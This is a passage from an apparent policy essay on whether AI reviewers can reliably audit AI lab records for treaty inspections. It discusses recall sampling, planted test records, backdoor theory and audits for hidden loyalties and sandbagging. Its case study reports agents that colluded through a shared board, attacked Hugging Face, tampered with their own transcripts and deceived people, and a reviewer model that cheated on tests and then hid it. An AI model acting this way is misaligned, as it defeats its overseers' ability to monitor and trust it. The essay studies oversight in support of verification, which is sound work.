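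Cormack and Grossman also report that a decade-old method of their own did about as well as the language model after learning from 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions. Once the documents were in a suitable form, it took eight seconds on an ordinary computer. They have an interest in this result, though their program builds on open-source code. In an inspection, such a program would have far fewer relevant examples to learn from. About 7% of the opioid documents were relevant, so 2,000 random ones would include nearly 150 relevant examples. If one record in 5,000 bore on a violation, 2,000 random records would probably include none. Their method selects examples better than random sampling does, but it still needs some violations to learn from. A language model can start from a written definition, which is probably its main advantage for inspectors.

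A smaller test suggests that language models do better on an easier task. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used Claude Opus 5.5 to decide from titles and abstracts which studies were relevant. An engineer who could not see the model's decisions then judged a random sample of 322 of the studies and included 53. The model had wrongly excluded two of those 53, which gives a recall of 96%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to nearly 100%. The model and the engineer agreed on 91% of titles and abstracts, but on only 80% of full texts.

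Agent transcripts are another kind of record, long and full of program output. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compares AI reviewers with human graders on transcripts from AI agent tests. In almost all cases, the AI reviewers were more likely to flag a transcript if people had judged its faults to be severe. But their performance varied greatly by model and kind of fault. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for tool failures, its flags had almost no relation to the human grades. Newer models may do better, but inspectors still could not assume that a model that reliably finds missing approvals would also find an agent evading the lab's controls. They would need to measure recall separately for each rule, and again whenever the model changed.

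### What an elusion sample shows when violations are rare

Consider a review of 10 million records. The tool flags 50,000, and people confirm that 2,000 of these are relevant. They then read a random 3,000 of the 9.95 million unflagged records and find one that is relevant. The best estimate is

missed records = 1/3,000 × 9,950,000 = about 3,300

recall = 2,000 / (2,000 + 3,300) = about 38%

This figure depends on a single record. If the sample had included two relevant records, the estimate would have been 23%, and with none, 100%. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. It comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples.

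| | Share of unflagged records that are relevant | Records missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable end of the interval | 0.0008% | about 84 | 96% |
| Best estimate | 0.033% | about 3,300 | 38% |
| Least favourable end | 0.19% | about 18,500 | 10% |

After reading 3,000 extra records, the inspectors still cannot tell whether the tool is excellent or nearly useless. Even if none of those records had been relevant, the 95% confidence limit would allow for one relevant record in every thousand that the tool did not flag. That would be 9,950 missed records, so recall could be as low as 17%.

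Larger samples help, but slowly. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%, the inspectors would have to show that the tool missed no more than 500 relevant records, or about one in 20,000 of the unflagged records. They would need to read some 60,000 unflagged records and find no relevant ones. At ten minutes each, this would take 10,000 hours, or more than five working years. Even a tool with 90% recall would usually fail this test, because it would leave about 220 relevant records unflagged, and there would be roughly a 74% chance that at least one of them appeared among the 60,000.

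Lawyers often use much smaller samples. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes their attachment to samples of 2,399 records, which are large enough to estimate a percentage to within two points with 95% confidence. Two per cent of 9.95 million is 199,000 records. If a sample that size contained no missed records, the upper limit would be lower, but about 12,000 records could still have been missed.

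The difficulty grows as violations become rarer. If the 10 million records include only 20 relevant ones and the tool finds 15, its recall is 75%. But a sample of 3,000 unflagged records has about one chance in 660 of including any of the five it missed, and would probably contain no relevant records even if the tool had missed 500. To be 95% confident that no more than five remained, inspectors would have to read about 39% of the unflagged records, or nearly 4 million, and find no relevant ones.

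Inspectors can learn more from the same amount of reading if they use the tool's ranking to choose their sample. They might take 2,000 of their 3,000 records from the 100,000 that ranked just below the cut-off. Each of those 2,000 would represent only 50 records in the collection, compared with about 3,300 in the original sample, so the estimate for that group would be much more precise. But the other 1,000 would have to represent 9.85 million. If a project used vocabulary that the model did not recognise, its records could easily be near the bottom of the ranking, where inspectors would now read fewer records.

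### Planted test records

When real violations are too rare to measure recall, inspectors can write records of made-up violations, mix them in with the lab's records and count how many the tool flags. Airports test their staff in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

If the tool flags 54 of 60 planted records, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. This interval is far narrower than the one from the elusion sample, and nobody has to read thousands of innocent records to get it. The interval also stays the same however rare real violations are.

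But 90% is the recall for planted records, and real violations may be harder to find. Perhaps 50 of the 60 planted records were blatant, such as an agent starting a large run and remarking that nobody had approved it, and the other ten were subtler, like run 32. A tool that found all the blatant records and four of the subtler ones would score 90%. If the lab's real violations were mostly like run 32, the tool would find about 40% of them. Inspectors should therefore report recall separately for each kind of planted record, even though the small groups will have wide intervals.

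People also plant only records they can imagine, in words that occur to them. The keyword searches in Blair and Maron's study failed for a similar reason. If the same people write the tool's instructions and the planted records, they will probably leave the same cases out of both. It would be better for a separate team to write the planted records, with help from someone who knows how AI labs work.

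Artificial records can also be too easy to spot. A real training run leaves a scheduler entry, a ticket and traces in the computing data, so a planted transcript with none of these would stand out when a tool compares the records. A language model might also detect the style of a record written by another language model. Inspectors could avoid this by staging a violation, in which lab staff let an agent start a small, harmless run without approval so that all the usual records appear. This test would be more realistic, but some lab staff would know about it in advance.

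Planted records also carry a political risk, because an inspected party could reasonably fear that its rival would present an invented violation as a real one. The inspectors could seal a list of the planted records before the review begins, and both sides could open it afterwards and remove every record on it. A low score on the planted records is easier to interpret than a high one. A tool that misses 20 of 60 obvious violations is not ready for use, but a tool that finds all 60 may still miss a kind of violation that nobody thought to plant.

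### Where the legal precedent breaks down

In a lawsuit, the party that holds the documents usually reviews them itself and hands over the relevant ones. The threat of punishment helps keep it honest. As Grossman and Cormack explain, a lawyer in a US federal case must certify that a response follows a reasonable inquiry, and the rules treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. Lewis and colleagues note that courts have punished parties for missing their stated recall targets. A state that hides records from treaty inspectors faces no such court. The inspecting party can protest, retaliate or withdraw from the treaty, but it may have no way to force the state to produce the records. All the recall figures above cover only collections that somebody has handed over, so they could be just as high if the most important records were missing.

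Courts can also leave the required accuracy open. LexBlog's *EDRM's TAR Guidelines Validity Measures and Considerations for Practitioners* (2019) reports that professional guidelines set no acceptable level of recall and instead tell reviewers to consider whether the benefit of further review would justify its cost. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite a 2024 order in litigation against Uber that required disclosure of recall but did not specify a percentage. There is even less legal precedent for using language models, and in January 2026 Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* found no authority declaring it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant. A judge can resolve these questions when a dispute arises, but two rival states would have to agree on the required recall, and on how to measure it, before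 the first inspection.

Legal review also usually looks for many relevant documents. The results of the 2009 trial imply that even the smallest of the five requests had about 2,200 of them. A team that missed a quarter would still have more than 1,600 documents to build a case from, and many of the missed documents would repeat facts in the ones it found. A single forbidden training run might leave only a handful of relevant records. Finding one could be enough to start an investigation, but a tool with an average recall of 90% could still miss them all, because whatever makes it miss one record may make it miss the others.

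## What happened when outside investigators used AI on a lab's records?

Between 29 July and 16 August 2026, three outside investigators used AI to review agent transcripts at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. They were there at OpenAI's invitation, not under a treaty. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, was chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR published their 91-page report on 26 August.

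### The incident and the terms of access

The investigators wanted to know why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 7 July, OpenAI began giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the specified way.

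OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

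METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not pursue the agents' use of similar boards during training since May, or their further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how good OpenAI's safeguards were and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

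METR took no payment but accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that served as the AI reviewer. The investigators used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's second monitor flags each week would cost $30 million, though most of those are probably far shorter.

OpenAI also controlled how quickly the investigators could use the model. It raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would take more than an hour and a half at the lowest limit and about ten minutes at the highest. The model's safety filters caused problems at first because they reacted to material about hacking, so OpenAI gave the investigators a version without them, which METR calls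 crucial to the work.

### How the account changed with more transcripts

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day of the first visit, the full board of 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. OpenAI had found the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet domain.

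On the second visit, the investigators tested whether the selection was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and had the AI reviewer look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the AI reviewer found the writer of only three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found the writers of six. So the selection was missing most of the writers, and the AI reviewer had overlooked at least half of those it did include, although six cases are far too few for a reliable recall figure.

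OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, METR puts the true share at roughly 30%. The selection made up about 22% of the transcripts the investigators eventually reviewed, so OpenAI's search terms did only slightly better than choosing transcripts at random. The keyword searches that Blair and Maron studied in 1985 had a similar average recall of 20%.

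For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied the 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. Some of these were already in the first selection, and the combined set came to about 1,300.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
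| 5–6 August | The same 285, with more time for the full message board | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | That agents had run large joint projects, that one agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts |

The published report could easily have left out everything in the last row. After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting the data would take a long time. It reversed that decision only after the tracing test showed how much was missing. Greenblatt writes that the team reached a decent understanding of many of these matters only on the final day.

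The investigators repeated the tracing test on the larger set with another 100 random messages. This time, the AI reviewer traced 93 of them to the exact action that had sent the message. For six more it found a likely author but not the action, usually because the transcript broke off early or had lost a section when the agent's computer reset. It could not trace one message at all. (METR's table of the outcomes adds up to 101, presumably because it counts one message twice.)

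A result of 93 out of 100 has a 95% interval from about 86% to 97%, which fits METR's estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR also concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of that activity. The sample supports this fairly well, since the AI reviewer found an author for 99 of the 100 messages. However, the 95% interval for that result extends to just under 95%.

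This was probably the best check in the investigation, and treaty inspectors could copy it. It compares two sets of records that should match, so a missing transcript shows up as a message without an author. Inspectors could pick 100 training runs at random from the computing data and look for the transcript or ticket behind each one. But the check can only find a missing record if the other set contains a trace of it. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever posting on the main board would not have appeared in the sample. The investigators knew that agents had also communicated in other places, though they judged this to be a small minority of the relevant messages. Tracing a message to its author also only shows that the right transcript is in the collection, and an AI reviewer could still miss a violation inside it.

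### The twelve passes

The investigators ran GPT-5.6 Sol over all the transcripts twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time. The model read one context window of a transcript at a time and listed any entries that showed the behaviour. It explained each entry and scored its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent running on the same model then read the highest-scoring entries and a random selection of the rest, looked at some of the transcripts, and wrote a report for the investigators.

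| What the pass looked for | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents had taken part |
| Communicating outside the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages on the board | Attempts, but no success that the investigators could see |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No other major target apart from OpenAI itself, on a quick reading |
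| Large joint projects | The investigators had no time to use much of the analysis |
| Team structures | The investigators had no time to use much of the analysis |
| Helping other agents for no benefit | Many examples |
| Deceiving people | Some examples, such as harmless descriptions attached to malicious changes |
| Evading security checks | Little time to read the analysis, so the report uses examples from the smaller set |
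| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts, some of them successful |
| Manipulating the agent's own written reasoning | No evidence |
| Warning people about the misconduct | Ten flags, of which three to six were real, and no agent went beyond considering it |

The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve passes, and read a fourth quickly. The AI reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages. At 300 words a page, one person would need about 20 hours to read a thousand pages once, without checking anything, and the pages were often hard to follow and didn't put the most important findings first. A faster AI reviewer would have made this worse. Inspectors would do better to limit how much their tool may write and require it to support each claim with the few relevant lines of transcript.

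METR gives no recall figure for any of the passes. For some findings this hardly matters. Even if the last pass had found only a quarter of the agents that thought about warning people, the true number would be at most about 24 out of 1,300, and it would still be fair to say that agents very rarely considered it. But METR also reports finding no agent that had succeeded in deleting earlier parts of its transcript. One missed case would overturn that finding, and METR says it cannot rule one out.

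An elusion sample, in which people check a random selection of the material the AI didn't flag, would have taken a very long time. A person needs about ten hours to read a context window of 200,000 tokens, so reading 100 randomly chosen windows would take about 1,000 hours. The investigators could have tested the AI reviewer much faster by planting a few dozen artificial examples of tampering and counting how many it flagged. They didn't, which is understandable given that they had two days on the premises at a time and new data arrived on the last evening.

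### What the AI reviewer did well and badly

One task that went well was working out when each action had taken place, since the transcripts gave only rough start and end times. Agents wrote a program that found places in the transcripts where an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, the investigators hid one known time and compared it with the estimate. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, although one estimate was nine hours out. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

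Other work was much less reliable. One AI reviewer left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up several differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators let an agent search freely for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up when checked, though it also found some real conflicts between agents. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages by project. It could not reliably separate plans to alter transcripts from plans to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories.

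The most worrying mistake was that an early pass for deception missed agents altering their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this only through follow-up work on the third visit, and then added a pass for it. That pass found alterations in about 7% of transcripts but still missed several, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. METR thinks it missed these mostly because the tampering was complex and happened in background processes that the AI reviewer struggled to follow.

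The AI reviewer also tended to accept the agents' own accounts of their actions. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reviewer to re-examine the case, it replied that the original summary may have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board. That approval came from the other agents taking part in the attack. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

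A treaty inspection could go wrong in the same way. In the case of run 32, the agent had a sensible scientific reason to use the leftover runs for something else. An AI reviewer that adopted the agent's point of view might summarise this as a promising change of direction and leave out that nobody had approved it. Inspectors could ask for the approval in a separate field, either filled in or blank, so that a persuasive explanation would not hide the lack of approval.

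METR had seen the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses before. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a summary the next month, METR (2026) reported that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary. This fits what happened at OpenAI, where the program for estimating times had a clear test of success, but deciding whether an agent was being deceptive did not. METR says that in both pieces of work, agents were often unreliable and showed poor judgment when analysing this kind of material. Better instructions helped somewhat, but METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

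Judging whether someone has tried to get around a rule depends heavily on anticipating an adversary. Matching approval numbers to training runs is much closer to the work that agents already do well.

### A reviewer that had taken part in the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol was both the AI reviewer and one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had since blocked access to the research model, so the investigators could not question it or test how it behaved in similar situations.

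METR found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed one. The investigators also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents helping each other might have made the model more inclined to do the same. METR already had some reason for suspicion from its own evaluation of the model in June (METR, 2026), conducted under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model cheated more often than any other publicly available model METR had tested, and then tried to hide it. METR's estimate of the longest tasks the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating.

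Cheating on a test to get a better score is different from protecting other agents from an investigation, and the known errors look more like gullibility than sabotage. An invented difference between two datasets, for instance, would protect nobody. But a gullible reviewer and a disloyal one could write the same charitable summary of a malicious act, and the investigators had little way to tell which kind they had. The second opinion on the stolen credentials came from the same model as the first and was even more lenient. A model from another company might have shared fewer of its biases.

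### Was there an alternative?

Greenblatt found that the AI reviewers often left out key details, made mistakes or sounded overconfident. They were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but this did not help much because each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. For the rest, they relied on summaries from other agents, much as the investigators did.

METR says the investigators had no realistic choice but to use AI, because a similar investigation without it would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) presents this reply alongside the report's admission that the agents were unreliable at the work. METR is surely right that six days was too short to do the work without AI. By the earlier estimate of 108 working years, even a hundred full-time readers would have needed more than a year.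 But OpenAI decided how much time was available. With several months, the investigators could have read many more of the important passages themselves, gone through the analysis they had no time for, and tested the AI reviewer on planted records. METR had itself suggested in July that a full investigation of such an incident might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

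Greenblatt thinks the team mapped the overall story and got a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned about some important topics, including helping each other and breaking the rules. His pessimism is mostly about later cases. These agents wrote their reasoning in ordinary language, were not generally much more capable than people, and took part in a smaller incident than those he expects in future. The investigators also had no strong reason to think the AI reviewer would deliberately undermine them. He doubts any of this will last, and he believes the difficulty of understanding what agents do is growing faster than the help better AI provides.

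Outside critics have focused on OpenAI's control over the work. The Indian Express points out that OpenAI dictated the terms, restricted the investigation to the week of the attack and allowed the researchers in for only a few days, so the full story may not have come out. METR partly concedes this. It writes that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector who needs the host's goodwill for the next visit has a reason to soften the current report. A treaty could remove that reason by giving inspectors a right to return.

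Even on these terms, the outside investigators added a great deal. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the main questions unanswered. He found METR's far more revealing. The Indian Express called METR's report the most comprehensive account so far, although OpenAI's covered a longer period.

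### How a treaty inspection would differ

In July, before the investigation began, METR listed the access that independent investigators would need. OpenAI gave METR only some of it. Treaty inspectors would need somewhat different access.

| Kind of access | What METR had called for | What it got | What treaty inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts of the incident | About 1,300, after two smaller selections | A full list of runs, and a free choice among them |
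| Models | The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack | Perhaps none, if the rule concerns approvals and not motives |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers | Interviews, including with people the lab did not suggest |
| Training data | The ability to search it for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope | Access only if the treaty restricts how labs train models |
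| Other records | Not the main concern | The message board | Approval tickets, scheduler logs, staff messages and computing data |

OpenAI helped the investigators in many ways. Its staff answered questions during a very busy period, collected new data, raised the limits on the AI reviewer, and repeated METR's tracing test on a larger scale even though the result showed that OpenAI's own selection was inadequate. A lab hiding a forbidden project could have kept the limit at 40 million tokens, disputed the test, and said that further data would take months to collect. Any of these would have looked like an ordinary practical difficulty. A treaty would therefore need to set the computing power for the review and the deadlines for handing over data in advance.

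The investigators also took several things on trust because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing important had happened between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which they saw only one transcript. They noticed nothing to contradict this, but a rival state would hardly accept such assurances from the lab it was inspecting.

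OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. METR was free to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and says it had not. Treaty inspectors would report mainly to their own government, which could presumably see more than the public. But if that government accused the other side of a violation, it would need evidence it could show to third countries, and the inspected party would have a strong incentive to call that evidence a trade secret.

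The investigators did much of their writing off-site, where they could no longer look things up in the records. They had lost track of which agent wrote one of their quotations, and they could not confirm whether an agent that seemed ready to sacrifice its own task for the group did so. Inspectors who may not take records home should finish checking every factual claim before they leave, or keep a sealed copy on the premises for later questions.

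METR's team also knew from the start that something had happened. The victim had published its own analysis of about 17,600 automated actions, and the team had approximate dates and the name of a message board to search for. Treaty inspectors would usually have none of this. If an agent started a training run without approval, no outside company would complain, and the inspectors would have to find that run among thousands of ordinary ones before they could investigate why it happened.

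## Does it matter who built the model that reads the records?

Without a complaint to guide them, treaty inspectors would probably never look at a forbidden run that the AI reviewer failed to flag. At OpenAI, the AI reviewer was also one of the models under investigation, but there is no sign that anyone designed it to protect the agents. In a treaty inspection, the lab that built the reviewer might have designed it to overlook forbidden runs.

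A builder could deliberately bias a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. For example, the model might judge records accurately but ignore any that contained a signal known only to the builder. With a hidden loyalty, which is broader, the model would favour the builder's interests whenever it could, and would deny this if asked. It would recognise records that could get the lab into trouble without needing a signal.

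Other biases are unintentional. A model may have been trained on one country's newspapers, its training data may not have included the job-scheduling software a foreign lab uses, or it may flag fewer problems in transcripts that resemble its own writing. Such a bias can have the same effect on a single record as a backdoor. But the right kind of planted test records would expose an accidental bias, whereas someone who built a backdoor would try to make sure the model passed any such test.

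### Four possible builders

| Who built the model | What the inspecting party would fear | What the inspected party would fear | Likely capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspected lab | A backdoor, a hidden loyalty, or leniency towards the lab's own agents | Little, apart from what an honest review might find | As good as any, and familiar with the lab's systems |
| The inspecting party | Theft of the model, if it runs at the lab | False accusations and the loss of trade secrets | Possibly very good, but the best model may be too valuable to send |
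| A third party that released it openly | A secret arrangement between the builder and the lab | A secret arrangement between the builder and the inspecting party | Probably some months behind the best |
| Both sides together | Tampering during training, and the loss of know-how to the other side | The same | Uncertain, and poor if both sides hold back their best methods |

The lab's own model is the most convenient choice because it is already on the premises, no records have to leave, and it may be able to interpret the project names. But it is also the model a cheating lab would have had the most opportunity to corrupt.

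If the inspecting party uses its own model, it has to decide where to run it. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. If the model runs at the lab, the inspecting party has to bring those weights into a building its rival controls, and anyone who copied them would have the model. If it runs in the inspecting party's own country, the lab's records have to cross the border. A government that refused to risk its best model would have to send an older one to review records from the lab's newest agents.

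An openly released model, whose weights anyone can download, avoids the theft problem. But in an inspection between the United States and China, it may be hard to find a capable one from a third country. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones at the price and performance the market demands. The strongest candidate could easily come from a Chinese lab, perhaps one that inspectors would visit.

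The loss in capability is disputed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in spring 2026. DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI also found that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the agency probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows the gap holding steady. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A model that took a year to approve would be well out of date before its first inspection. It might still match approvals to training runs well, but it would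 be less able to follow a newer agent's attempts to hide what it has done.

If the two sides built the model together, both could examine the training data and the code. Scher and Thiergart find a mutually trusted AI system attractive partly because it could check a complicated claim and reveal only the answer. But to build a good joint model, the leading side would have to teach its rival how to make one, which is nearly the opposite of what American export controls are meant to do. The two sides could save most of the work by training an existing open model further, but they would then inherit whatever its original builder had put in it.

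### What the mathematics of backdoors shows

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loan applications. A dishonest company could return a model that passes all the bank's tests but approves any application containing a tiny secret change, and then sell that change to applicants. An AI reviewer that sorts records into "flag" and "ignore" does a similar job, so a dishonest builder could give a lab a way to make the reviewer ignore any records the lab chooses.

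One of their theorems applies to a tester who can give the model inputs and see the outputs, but can't look inside it. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, a builder can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no tester with a realistic amount of computing power can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Only someone with the backdoor's secret key can produce such an input, and seeing a few examples doesn't help anyone else make more.

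A tester with the weights might still notice the extra machinery, so Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for a much narrower class of models. For a method called random Fourier features, they show that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The builder follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They prove a similar result for a simple neural network, assuming instead that a faint pattern in noisy data is hard to find.

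These stronger proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer that keeps its random starting values. Training a language model adjusts many layers over very many steps, so the same proofs may not carry over. Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept. The theorem about testers who can't look inside a model isn't limited to such networks. Inspectors therefore can't treat a long series of good test results as proof that a model has no backdoor, though the theorem isn't evidence that any particular model has one.

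The possible remedies all have limits. Inspectors could train the model a little more to try to destroy a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show how a builder could make one that survives this. They could add random noise to the inputs, which works only if they know roughly how large the secret change that triggers the backdoor is. Or they could verify the training itself, including the source of the random numbers. The need to verify that source is the main technical argument for a joint model, since both sides could contribute to the random numbers and neither could choose them alone.

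Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on corrupted training examples. The training procedure has to learn the secret condition from those examples, so a defender with the weights and an equal number of examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and defeated this kind of reconstruction.

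This would help most if an outsider had slipped bad data into the training of an otherwise honest model. A lab that builds the whole model can corrupt it in other ways, and Kaneko excludes those, including the ones Goldwasser and colleagues use. The defender must also start with examples of the secret condition, which inspectors would not have if they had never seen the backdoor operate.

### How often audits find a hidden loyalty

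Since no proof is available that a model is free of hidden behaviour, inspectors would have to look for it experimentally. Researchers study how well this works by training models to misbehave and asking auditors to find the misbehaviour without being told what it is.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if any guess was correct. *AuditBench* also describes a 2025 experiment in which four teams of people examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could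 only send the model questions, did not.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, which was to detect models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. A disloyal AI reviewer would do this when checking its own lab's violations. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify which ones did. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave models a loyalty to one politician that appeared only in certain conversations.

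| Experiment | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four teams, 2025 | Weights and training data for three teams, questions only for the fourth | The three succeeded and the fourth failed |
| Taylor and colleagues | The model's internal workings | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same, with permission to train the models | 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation only | 35.5% of attempts successful |
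| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation plus the most useful extra tool | 58.0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed sets of questions, without knowing whom the model served | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | The same questions, adapted by auditors who knew whom it served | 0 to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

The auditors in Taylor's study spent 160 working hours on the first phase and 80 more on the second. In the first phase they judged only one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have got two or three right on average. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three honest ones, which the other team had given odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors. False suspicion would also be a problem in a treaty, because either side could use it to reject every model the other proposed.

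Unlike most of these auditors, treaty inspectors would know which party a disloyal model was likely to serve. But in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, that knowledge raised the success rate only to 17% at best. The audit by Sheshadri and colleagues may underestimate what auditors can achieve, because it used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards. However, the auditor's success rate averaged only 22% on the group of models whose training made them hardest to audit, and a state would presumably train its model at least as carefully.

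A clean audit is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and that their audit finds 58% of such loyalties and never accuses an honest model. After a clean audit, the chance is

0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = about 4.5%

If the audit finds only 22% of hidden loyalties, the chance falls from 10% to about 8%.

Inspectors may have more success if they try to remove the bias without first proving that it exists. Taylor and colleagues found that further training on a single correct example of a task restored the full performance of the sandbagging models. The training sometimes improved honest models too, which made it a poor way to detect sandbagging, but that matters little to inspectors who only want a better reviewer. They could train any model on a few correctly judged violations before using it. However, examples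 from other tasks did little good, so inspectors would need to guess which kind of violation the model had learned to ignore. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to correct than real ones.

### Why published weights do not settle the matter

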